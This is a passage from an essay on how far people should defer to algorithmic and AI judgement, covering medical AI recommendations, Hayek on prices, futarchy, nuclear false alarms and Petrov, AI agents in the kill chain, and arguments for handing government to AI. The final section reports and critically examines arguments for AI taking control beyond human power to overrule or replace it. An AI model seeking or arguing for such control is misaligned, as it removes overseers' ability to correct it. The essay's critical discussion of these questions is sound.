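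Nobody has to use these systems, and Doctronic's patients and their pharmacists can ask for a doctor to review a case. The Utah Department of Commerce says its agreement for a third pilot doesn't waive liability if a patient is harmed. A patient who uses one of these systems trusts its decision about her prescription, but she can still refuse the treatment, see a doctor or sue.

### Refusing an accurate recommendation

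The throat cancer patient could trust a system's predictions but refuse its choice because she valued her voice. A patient can also refuse for a reason that has nothing to do with medicine. Suppose a man has a dangerous bulge in his aorta, the body's largest artery, and the hospital's system recommends surgery this week. It predicts a 72% chance that he will be alive in five years if he has the operation now, and a 71% chance if he waits six weeks, because the bulge might burst in the meantime. His daughter is getting married abroad in five weeks. He has only a 35% chance of being well enough to go if he has surgery now, but a 98% chance if he waits.

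All of these predictions are correct, and the man believes them. By waiting, he gives up one percentage point of survival and gains 63 points in his chance of being at the wedding. If *S* is the value he places on being alive in five years and *W* is the value he places on being at the wedding, he should wait when

0.63*W* > 0.01*S*,

which means when the wedding is worth more than about a sixty-third of *S*. Many fathers would think that it is. If he does too, he is right to refuse the system's recommendation, because the system was choosing the longest life and he wants something else as well.

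The father's refusal differs from the doctor's override when she saw the pendant. She rejected the system's account of the facts, whereas he accepts it and uses it to make his choice. Another patient with the same scan and no wedding to attend should probably have the surgery this week. The father is entitled to wait, even if he keeps his reason to himself.

If his doctor explains the risk of waiting and records his decision, she is in a safer legal position than a doctor who overrides the system on her own judgement. If waiting six weeks is a reasonable alternative, the rule in *Montgomery* requires her to tell him about it as well as the recommendation. If the system had displayed only "operate this week", he would have had to guess how dangerous waiting was, and he might have missed the wedding over a difference of one percentage point.

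## Is following the market a way of giving up judgement?

Millions of people already follow a procedure they don't understand when they respond to market prices. When the price of tin or the rent on a flat goes up, they change their plans, usually without knowing why it rose. A patient who disagrees with a recommendation can refuse it and ask her doctor for reasons, but people responding to prices have nobody to refuse or ask. Some economists think they are right to follow prices even so.

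### The price of tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known defence of following the market in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody has all the knowledge needed to run an economy, because much of it concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows that one of her machines is idle. Hayek thought a central planner could never get this knowledge from statistics, since statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter.

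Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for it. The people who use tin don't need to know which happened, only that they should now use less.

Suppose the price of tin rises from $20 to $26 a kilogram. A factory that makes food cans could use glass instead, at a cost of $24 for each kilogram of tin it saves. A factory that makes solder has no substitute worth using until tin costs $40. The can factory switches to glass and the solder factory keeps using tin, so the tin goes where it is harder to replace. To get the same result, a planner would need to know both figures, and the can factory may not have worked out its own before the price rose.

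Hayek compared people in this position to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people use less tin without being ordered to, when only a handful know why it is scarce.

The can factory's owner hasn't given up her judgement by responding to the price. She decides whether to switch to glass. If she thinks the price will soon fall, she can run down her stock and wait, and she will save money if she is right. Her decision also affects the price that everyone else sees, though usually by very little. Raz's homeowner, by contrast, had to pay the arbitrator's £6,000 whatever he thought of the ruling.

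### Submitting to the market

Hayek had described the same arrangement more harshly a year earlier, in *The Road to Serfdom*. He wrote that civilisation had grown because people submitted to the market's impersonal forces, even when those forces frustrated their plans. Someone who has to change occupation may never learn why, because the reasons involve more facts than any one mind can grasp. Hayek thought people who refused to submit to anything they couldn't understand would destroy the civilisation they depended on.

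Hayek didn't think a planned economy would spare them this. Its director couldn't tell the man why he had to move to another job without explaining and defending the whole plan. The director would also have to rank people's claims, for instance by deciding whether a poor Romanian peasant's needs were more urgent than those of a still poorer Albanian. Hayek concluded that the only alternative to the market was the "equally uncontrollable and therefore arbitrary power of other men".

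That conclusion is too strong. Voters can remove a government, so its power is easier to control than Hayek suggests, and a country can tax and regulate its markets without planning its whole economy. Hayek himself wanted everyone to have a guaranteed minimum. But he was right that someone who escapes an impersonal procedure may end up subject to other people's decisions, which may be no easier to understand.

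People who follow the market keep their judgement and their standing over their own dealings, but they have no standing over the combined result of everyone's dealings. A nurse, for example, can set her own aims, such as earning less to spend more time with her children. She can also decide what wage to ask for, and leave one hospital for another that pays more. But if thousands of separate decisions close the only factory in her town, she has no say in that outcome and, because nobody chose it, no one to object to.

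Her power to leave is also limited. She can leave an employer, but she can't easily leave the labour market, and without savings she can't wait long for a better offer.

### Money and votes

The tin went where it was harder to replace partly because both factories could pay for it. Suppose heating fuel runs short. A pensioner would give up almost anything to heat her one room, but can spend only £5 a day. Her neighbour will pay £20 a day to keep his swimming pool warm. If there is enough fuel for only one of them, the neighbour will get it. Prices reflect how much people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want something.

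The American political scientist Charles Lindblom therefore questioned whether market outcomes are just. *Still Trashing the Market*, the Mises Institute's hostile review of one of his books, dismissed the idea that people with large incomes owe their opportunities to society as a "sophism". That dispute is about who deserves their wealth, but even if the neighbour earned all his money honestly, his bids would still count for more than the pensioner's.

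Lindblom also argued that markets limit what voters can decide, as Farrelly (2007) summarises in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*. A government can't simply order businesses to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, some firms might cut jobs and others might move abroad. The resulting unemployment would punish the government even if no business intended it to, so politicians rarely try such reforms. Lindblom noted that democratic nation states had arisen only alongside market systems, but he thought no market society could become fully democratic.

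Some of this "punishment" is useful information. If a bakery closes because customers won't pay what its bread now costs to make, the government learns something about its policy. But a company that could afford the new wage and threatens to leave unless it gets a tax cut is using its bargaining power. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* finds an example of what Lindblom called the "privileged position of business" in Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where his company Tesla opened a huge factory. Voters may find it hard to tell whether a company is facing a real cost or making a threat.

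A government in this position is like a doctor who may override an AI system but expects to be sued if she does. It keeps the right to decide but faces a penalty for using it. Still, following the market doesn't mean handing over that right. According to The New York Review of Books, Lindblom held in *Politics and Markets* that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. Governments define property and enforce contracts, and they can change those rules if they are willing to accept the consequences.

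### Prices, forms and pixels

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, treats markets and bureaucracies as older systems akin to AI. He argues that all three handle more information than a person could by first reducing the world to narrow inputs. A market takes in prices, a bureaucracy (including an army's) takes in entries on forms, and an image-recognition system takes in pixels. They usually get their information in different ways: "markets seduce, bureaucracies command, and machines scavenge".

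Danzig points out that people tolerate a lot of obscurity in markets. Investors keep trading even though newspapers explain yesterday's share prices in several incompatible ways. He thinks people subject to these systems are bothered more by the system's failure to understand them. A caller stuck in an automated telephone menu wants it to recognise that her problem isn't one of the five options, and she rarely cares how the menu works.

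On this point AI now differs from markets and bureaucracies. A language model can read a father's account of his daughter's wedding, which no price or tick-box could convey. Danzig also wrote that machines could find correlations but only people could have insight into causes, and he quoted an expert who said AI almost entirely lacked humanlike concepts. That description is out of date now that AI systems can prove new theorems. His comparison now fits a program that sorts scans better than it fits the most capable AI.

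Hayek's defence of markets gives some support to deferring to AI. He quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. If that is right, a doctor can't reject an AI system merely because she doesn't understand how it reaches its answers.

But the price of tin depends on its users' choices. If every factory's buyers repeated last month's order without thinking, the price would stop reflecting what they knew about their factories' needs. A market therefore works only while many of the people in it keep using their judgement. An AI system's decisions, however, need not depend on the choices of the people they affect. A hospital's system could go on reading scans accurately long after every doctor there had stopped looking at them, so the doctors could not tell from its results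 that they had lost their own ability to judge scans.

Danzig describes Uber as a hybrid of the kinds of intelligence he compares. Its software can propose a fare, but passengers can decline the ride and drivers can decline the passenger.

An AI that allocated all the tin according to its own plan would be closer to Hayek's planner than to his market. It could process far more information than a planning board in 1945, which answers part of his objection. But it would still need the can factory's figure of $24, which the owner might not work out until a higher price gave her a reason to. Someone would also have to choose the plan's goal, and everyone else would have to live under that choice.

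### The flash crash

People who follow markets don't always let them run. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 9% in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered (TD Ameritrade, 2020). Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

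At 2.32 p.m. a fund manager's program began selling E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Then they began selling too, and rapidly traded contracts back and forth among themselves.

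This made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If the traders pushed the total to 50,000 by trading with each other, it would try to sell 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to buy. The program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which was wrong that afternoon.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that buyers then came back and prices steadied. The program kept selling until 2.51, but by then the market was rising.

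The wider stock market also had rules for halting trading, but the SEC notes that they applied only after the Dow had fallen by 10%. Regulators have since made them stricter. Under the rules in the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, before 3.25 p.m. trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average and doesn't come back within 15 seconds. The market-wide rules halted trading on four days in March 2020.

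The people who wrote these rules had to decide only how fast a price could move before something had probably gone wrong, not what any share was worth. The rules therefore catch only what Raz would have called clear mistakes, and a price that drifts to a badly wrong level over three years will never trigger a halt.

A five-second pause was enough in Chicago because other people and programs had made their own estimates of what the contracts were worth and were ready to buy. Pausing an AI system would help much less at a hospital where nobody could read a scan anymore.

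### Voting on goals, betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson would give markets a much larger role. In *Futarchy*, he proposes a form of government in which people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law if a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise that measure.

Suppose the representatives create a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100, and someone proposes a new school system. Traders buy contracts that will pay $1 for each point on the index in ten years. One kind pays only if the proposal becomes law, and the other only if it doesn't. Buyers of the kind that doesn't pay get their money back. If the first kind trades at $62 and the second at $59, traders expect the new schools to add three points, and the proposal passes.

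Hanson argues that governments often adopt policies that well-informed people already know are bad. Betting gives such people a reason to speak up, and people who overrate their knowledge eventually lose money. He cites evidence that betting markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. That is encouraging, but printer sales become known within months, whereas the effects of a school system take decades to appear.

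Futarchy divides decisions much as informed consent does: one side supplies the predictions and the other supplies the values. But a patient who accepts her surgeon's predictions can still refuse the operation, while a citizen who accepted the market's prediction about schools could not refuse the new system. She could only campaign to change the index or, if she thought the prediction was wrong, bet against it. If an AI system made the predictions instead of a market, she could not bet against them either.

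The scheme depends on the index. If the index were GDP, a law requiring parents to pay one another for looking after each other's children would raise it, though no child would get more care. Hanson replies that GDP may be good enough, and that representatives could improve on it by adding happiness, health, leisure and the environment. They would still have to decide how much each was worth before seeing what they would have to give up for it. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. The father with the bulging aorta could weigh the wedding against the surgery because he saw the figures for both. A voter who had set the index's weights years earlier might find that, under those weights, her village school now had to close.

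Small groups may also end up choosing the values. Some organisations that run on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) are interested in futarchy. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) suggests that futarchy may improve their decisions, but warns that a handful of people could determine the values built into a particular market, even if members approve that market in a routine vote.

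Traders can sometimes profit by making the decision worse. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this can happen in certain decision markets even when the trader knows all the facts and has no stake in the policies themselves. Suppose policy A would bring the index to 60, and its contracts correctly trade at $60. Policy B would bring it to 50, but its contracts trade at only $30. A trader who knows this can buy B until its price reaches $50, then sell A until its price drops to $49. The government adopts B because its price is higher, so his sales of A are void and cost him nothing. His B contracts, some of which he bought for little more than $30, are each worth $50. Other traders could stop him by pushing A's price back up, if they had enough money and noticed in time.

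Another objection is that these markets may measure the wrong thing. Patients in intensive care die more often than other patients, mainly because they were sicker to begin with. Someone betting on whether a patient will die "if he goes into intensive care" should therefore bet on a high risk, even if intensive care would help him. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that futarchy has the same problem, because its prices show what to expect if a government adopts a policy, which can differ from what the policy would cause.

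Bolton Bailey tested a version of this objection on Manifold, a prediction market website. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin had the higher price when the market closed would be flipped, and its contracts would pay $1 for heads. Traders on the other coin would get their money back. A day before the market closed, everyone would learn whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails.

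Given what people knew at the start, coin A was the better choice, but they were right to bid far more for coin B. If B turned out to always land tails, its price would collapse, A would be flipped instead, and their bets on B would be refunded. Their bets would count only if B always landed heads, so someone who paid 90 cents for a contract on B would almost certainly get either $1 or her 90 cents back.

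The prices became correct once everyone knew what B was, but Dynomight described a variant in which they could stay wrong until the end. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before the decision, and thinks governments could usually avoid this. They could announce each decision just before making it, let people with inside knowledge trade, or run a new market at each possible decision time with "wait" as one of the options. Making some decisions at random would also remove the bias. But if only one decision in 100 were random, and only bets on those decisions counted, traders would get refunds the other 99 times and have little reason to study the policies.

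Hanson's remedies would be easier to try in a company than in a country. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes his suggestion that a market could estimate whether a company's share price would rise if it dismissed its chief executive. Shareholders already broadly agree on share price as a measure, so nobody would have to invent an index. But directors may be most likely to dismiss a chief executive when they have privately discovered something terrible. Traders would then expect a low share price after a dismissal, even if the dismissal was the right decision. Letting the directors trade on what they knew could correct the market's estimate, but laws against insider trading generally forbid it.

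## What did Cold War nuclear command leave to human judgement?

Nuclear commanders expected to have only minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. In 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate against a Soviet missile attack. Both superpowers therefore settled as much as they could in advance and left the remaining decisions to very few people.

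### One person's decision

The order to drop atomic bombs on Japan was a kind of procedure, under which General Carl Spaatz was to drop the first bomb once the weather allowed after about 3 August 1945, and others as soon as they were ready. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, finds that President Harry Truman neither chose the targets nor started the process that produced the order. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's role "one of noninterference". But on 10 August, the day after the second bomb hit Nagasaki, Truman stopped the procedure by barring the army from dropping a third bomb without his express authority. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

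Since 1948, formal American policy has been that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Truman wanted to keep that decision away from "some dashing lieutenant colonel". Later officials defended the rule on the grounds that one person can decide quickly. The president needs nobody's agreement, even if every adviser objects.

In practice, presidents choose mainly from attacks that planners have already prepared. The planners pick the targets, match weapons to them and ask lawyers to check the result. A military officer carries the list of options wherever the president goes. President Carter complained that it was too complicated to use in a hurry, so planners simplified it. A former military aide compared the simplified version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president can ask for an attack that isn't on the list, but planners could not design a large one in the minutes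 available.

### Always and never

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe three demands that governments make of nuclear weapons. The weapons must always be available when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack. Nobody must use them by accident or without permission. And civilians must control them more tightly than they control other weapons. These demands conflict. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from the president will stop a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it will also stop a loyal officer from using it if the president is dead.

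President Dwight Eisenhower delegated some decisions in advance. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. By 1959 certain commanders could also respond to a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach him. Feaver and Geers note that this was cheap and left the legal authority with the president, and that an enemy could no longer disarm the country by killing him. But commanders had to be able to send orders that looked authorised to everyone below them, whether or not they were. The president could withdraw the instructions in ordinary times, but not in the emergency they were meant for, when nobody could reach him.

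Until 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. All the advisers who discussed the orders with President Lyndon Johnson recommended changing them, and he agreed. Later presidents withdrew more of the commanders' authority, and Knight-Boyle reports that their last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992.

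In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could respond. If certain conditions held, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the country's missiles. Perimeter left the decision to retaliate to officers who would know very little about what had happened. But it may also have made false alarms less dangerous, since leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

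American missile crews work under a two-person rule, so neither officer can launch alone. Five crews share control of 50 missiles, which launch if any two crews turn their keys. Suppose each crew has a 90% chance of carrying out a valid order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly trying to launch in a crisis. If the crews act independently, the voting rule raises the chance that a valid order leads to a launch to 99.95% and cuts the chance of a wrongful launch to about 1 in 100,000, even without any locks. The rule therefore serves both the "always" goal, that missiles launch when ordered, and the "never" goal, that they don't launch otherwise. But it also weakens the officers' power to refuse. If each crew had a 50% chance of rejecting an order, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time.

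### Who had no say

In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls that around midnight, in an underground launch centre in Montana, he and his crewmate received an order from the Pentagon to prepare to fire dozens of nuclear missiles. Launch officers must refuse an unlawful order, but they have almost no way to recognise one, because the message doesn't include the president's reasons. Knight-Boyle concludes that only senior officers at the command centres would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told her that he would have asked what was happening, and that he found it implausible that such officers would carry out an illegal order.

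In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Richard Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. The officials would have had no duty to obey Schlesinger. An informal safeguard like this works only if an officer is willing to disobey the president without clear legal backing.

Citizens had even less say. They could judge the policy and vote for a president, but they couldn't see the war plans or object to a particular attack that could get them killed. In a poll published in 2023, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority. Foreign governments had little say either. Truman refused to promise the British prime minister a say in the use of atomic bombs, even though American bombers were using British bases.

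### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, he heard that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later reported that someone had inadvertently fed test data into the live warning system.

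Accounts differ on how close the officers came to believing the warning. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm it. By then, bomber crews had boarded their planes and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. The National Security Archive reports in a posting that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. But NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

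The next year's alarms came from a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check its communication lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the alarm on 3 June. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

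Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked because people had correctly evaluated the machines' mistake. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is less favourable. NORAD appears to have told Strategic Air Command within about three minutes that its sensors showed no attack, but officers later called two conferences, the second with more senior people, and took about half an hour to end the alert. They had checklists for an attack but none for what to do when they stopped trusting a machine. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

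Both assessments are partly right. Starting an engine is easy to reverse, and nobody came close to launching a missile. But the officers kept following the procedure after they stopped believing the warning that triggered it, much as a doctor who doubts a biopsy is needed might order one because the rules require it.

### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov was in command of a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when a siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. The satellite system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his commander that the alarm was false, though he wasn't sure. "I was only 50/50," he recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

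He had three reasons for doubt. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that he understood the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, and he decided that nobody would start one with five missiles. He also knew the satellite system well. *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs, and notes that the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Finally, ground radars had detected nothing.

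This last reason was weak at first. The radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with about 30 from the satellites, so they would have shown nothing in the early minutes of a real attack either. As time passed, the lack of radar detections became better evidence that there was no attack.

Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds above the field probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

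Petrov was probably not the last person who could have prevented a war, although he became known as the man who saved the world. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, said that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before retaliating. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear who had authority to launch at the time, and that the warnings may have gone automatically to the General Staff. Petrov still made the right decision, and a mistaken confirmation from him would have reached leaders who already feared a surprise attack.

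### How much an alarm proves

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. A country that always retaliated on such an alarm would be starting a nuclear war by mistake about 99 times in 100.

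These numbers are invented, but warnings did far outnumber attacks. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which officers considered a possible threat to North America, and none of the threats was an attack.

The details of an alarm matter too. Suppose an alarm would initially show a handful of missiles in 1% of real attacks and half of false alarms, and over 1,000 missiles in the other 99% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. Suppose also that the sensors' own displays would be blank in 1% of real attacks and 99% of false alarms.

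| What an officer sees | Odds that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| An alarm, with no details | 1 to 101 |
| An alarm showing five missiles | About 1 to 5,000 |
| An alarm showing over 1,000 missiles | About 1 to 5 |
| Over 1,000 missiles, but nothing on the sensors' own displays | About 1 to 500 |

Petrov's judgement helped because he considered how the Americans were likely to attack and how unreliable the satellite system was, and the system took neither into account. His evidence was weaker than in a broken-leg case, since neither fact settled whether the alarm was false. But it was much better than a hunch, and it would have been useful even if the satellites had usually been more accurate than he was.

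His rule about five missiles could have failed in other circumstances. The false alarm of 1979 had the features of an all-out attack (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*), so the rule would not have exposed it. The rule might also have led him to dismiss a real but limited strike. A study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that American presidents were horrified by plans for total nuclear war and looked for smaller options.

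Even if a more accurate warning system made false alarms 100 times rarer, so that they happened on one night in 100,000, an alarm would still be genuine only about half the time. No one could confirm the false alarm rate from experience, because engineers would need more than 800 years without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it.

### Judgement and the arrangements around it

After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the country would probably see more false warnings, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The history partly supports him. In all three years, people noticed that the evidence didn't fit an attack, and no machine could launch an American missile by itself.

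But people had also created the danger. They had kept missiles ready to launch within minutes and connected test software to a live warning system. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for money for a separate test computer and been refused. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual errors to avoid admitting that the organisation itself was at fault.

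Better procedures did reduce the risk. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen that let its officers see, for the first time, what it was sending to other command posts. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told him, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not create a false signal in both views at once.

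These changes left the judgement to people, but gave them better evidence or stopped a rule from forcing them to act before they had looked at it. More time would help in the same way. Winnefeld (2019) argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer, and Blair would abolish the option of launching on a warning. Either change would require weapons and communications that could survive an attack, and a president who waited might lose many land-based missiles. But if most alarms are false, waiting is usually right, and less depends on how well one frightened officer reasons.

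The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the safeguards were good. A Hudson Institute paper cites what Sagan calls "the catch 22 of close calls", in which the same false alarm can be evidence that the system catches errors or that it nearly failed. Suppose there were 20 serious alarms. The chance of avoiding war was 82% if each alarm had a 1% chance of causing one, and 36% if each had a 5% chance. Avoiding war is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely at the lower risk. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence for safety, because a large nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record.

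The surviving stories are also a biased sample. People remember Petrov because he overrode a machine and was right. They are less likely to hear about an error that a computer filtered out, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of the false messages its own equipment produced. The record also includes Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the only two nuclear attacks in history, which followed human decisions and involved no false alarm or malfunction.

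### Human control now

The American nuclear policy review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use these weapons. These commitments would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they can't ensure that the person in the loop can tell a true warning from a false one. In 1980, officers could telephone NORAD about a strange number on a screen. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that such a call might not help if the screen showed an AI system's assessment and NORAD didn't know how the system had reached it.

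Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in war*, argue that AI will make human judgement in war more important. They use "judgment" more narrowly than this report does, to mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They contrast it with prediction, which fills in missing information. They argue that as prediction gets easier, armies will make more predictions, and someone will have to decide what to do about each one. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to do best where data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy. They warn that automation is risky where the goal is clear but the data are poor. Missile warning is such a case, because the question is simple but nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

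Their claim that machines don't understand why a prediction matters is weaker now that commanders can explain their aims to a language model in ordinary words. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that this ability is the problem. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) She imagines a commander who tells an AI agent that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which sensors to use, which reports to rely on and how to reconcile them. It detects a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes, in images from three cameras and names the most likely truck.

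The commander still decides whether to attack, but the agent has made most of the judgements that decision depends on. Davidovic concludes that armies' use of such agents to combine battlefield data or manage lethal operations is incompatible with the human judgement that international proposals on such weapons require. She considers a ban unrealistic. She also acknowledges that the extent to which armies use these agents is unclear, though the American defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

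Commanders have always relied on staff to choose and interpret evidence. If an agent does this more accurately, it may save the hostage, and people could die if the commander refuses to use it. That is a good reason to use the agent's answer, but not to make it the commander's only source of information. Thom Hawkins, writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that as decisions speed up, commanders have less time to understand an AI system's logic and feel pressure to act anyway. In 1980, officers could compare NORAD's numbers with data directly from some of the sensors. An army could keep a similar check by giving a second team the original data and enough time to study it, but saving that time is one of the main reasons armies want the agents.

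## Would greater accuracy give AI a right to govern?

In 1980, officers could still telephone NORAD and decide that a machine was wrong. Some people who build or write about AI think humanity should eventually give up the power to overrule AI decisions about its future, because they believe AI will make better decisions than people can. By November 2026, executives at rival AI companies were arguing about this in public.

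### The case for handover

In October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander defended handover, the idea of putting AI in control, in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at people's expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first, and think people may be better off with AI in control if it is aligned, meaning it has the aims people intended.

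Parekh lists Alexander's five versions as Kemalist AI, President Claude (after Anthropic's AI model), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political theory, a night-watchman state does little except prevent violence, theft and fraud, so an AI in that role would presumably not interfere in most of people's lives. The God version would give AI far more power. In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander writes that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version.

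Handing government over to an AI is easiest to accept if a state is simply a service provider. On this view, a government supplies safety, courts and hospitals much as a water company supplies water, and people should judge it by what they receive. Few customers want a vote on which pumps the water company uses. If an AI could deliver more peace and better health than a parliament, people would have good reason to let it govern instead.

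But a water company doesn't decide whether water matters more than schools, and it can't imprison anyone. Its customers can also complain to a regulator or sue. After a handover, no regulator would have authority over the AI, so people would have less protection from their government than they now have from their water company.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives a more detailed argument. The pseudonymous blogger expects AI to become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people, just as new technology forces people to make very hard decisions quickly. Nearly every past society did things that now look monstrous, and ours is probably making moral mistakes too. An AI that reasoned carefully about morality might notice them. The essay compares handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let other people decide for them,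 and points out that each generation leaves the world to the next without fixing its values in advance.

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand power to an AI yet. People would first need strong evidence that the AI wasn't scheming, was very good at philosophy and had stable preferences. It should also have proved itself on something smaller, such as running a company. And it should remain willing to change its values, meaning through its own reflection. That condition wouldn't let people replace an AI whose new values they disliked.

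Much of the argument depends on how much better the AI's decisions would be. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world. Bentham's Bulldog expects the world to lack even that guidance if people stay in control, and guesses that it would then have less than a tenth of the compromise world's value. So if the best world is worth 100, human control is worth less than 1. On these figures, handing control to AI would be a good bet even with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a bet, and an AI with bad aims could make the world much worse than worthless. Still, the guesses make such a bet look attractive, which is a reason to be suspicious of them.

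### From driving to governing

According to Mills, supporters of handover also point to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less, or not at all.

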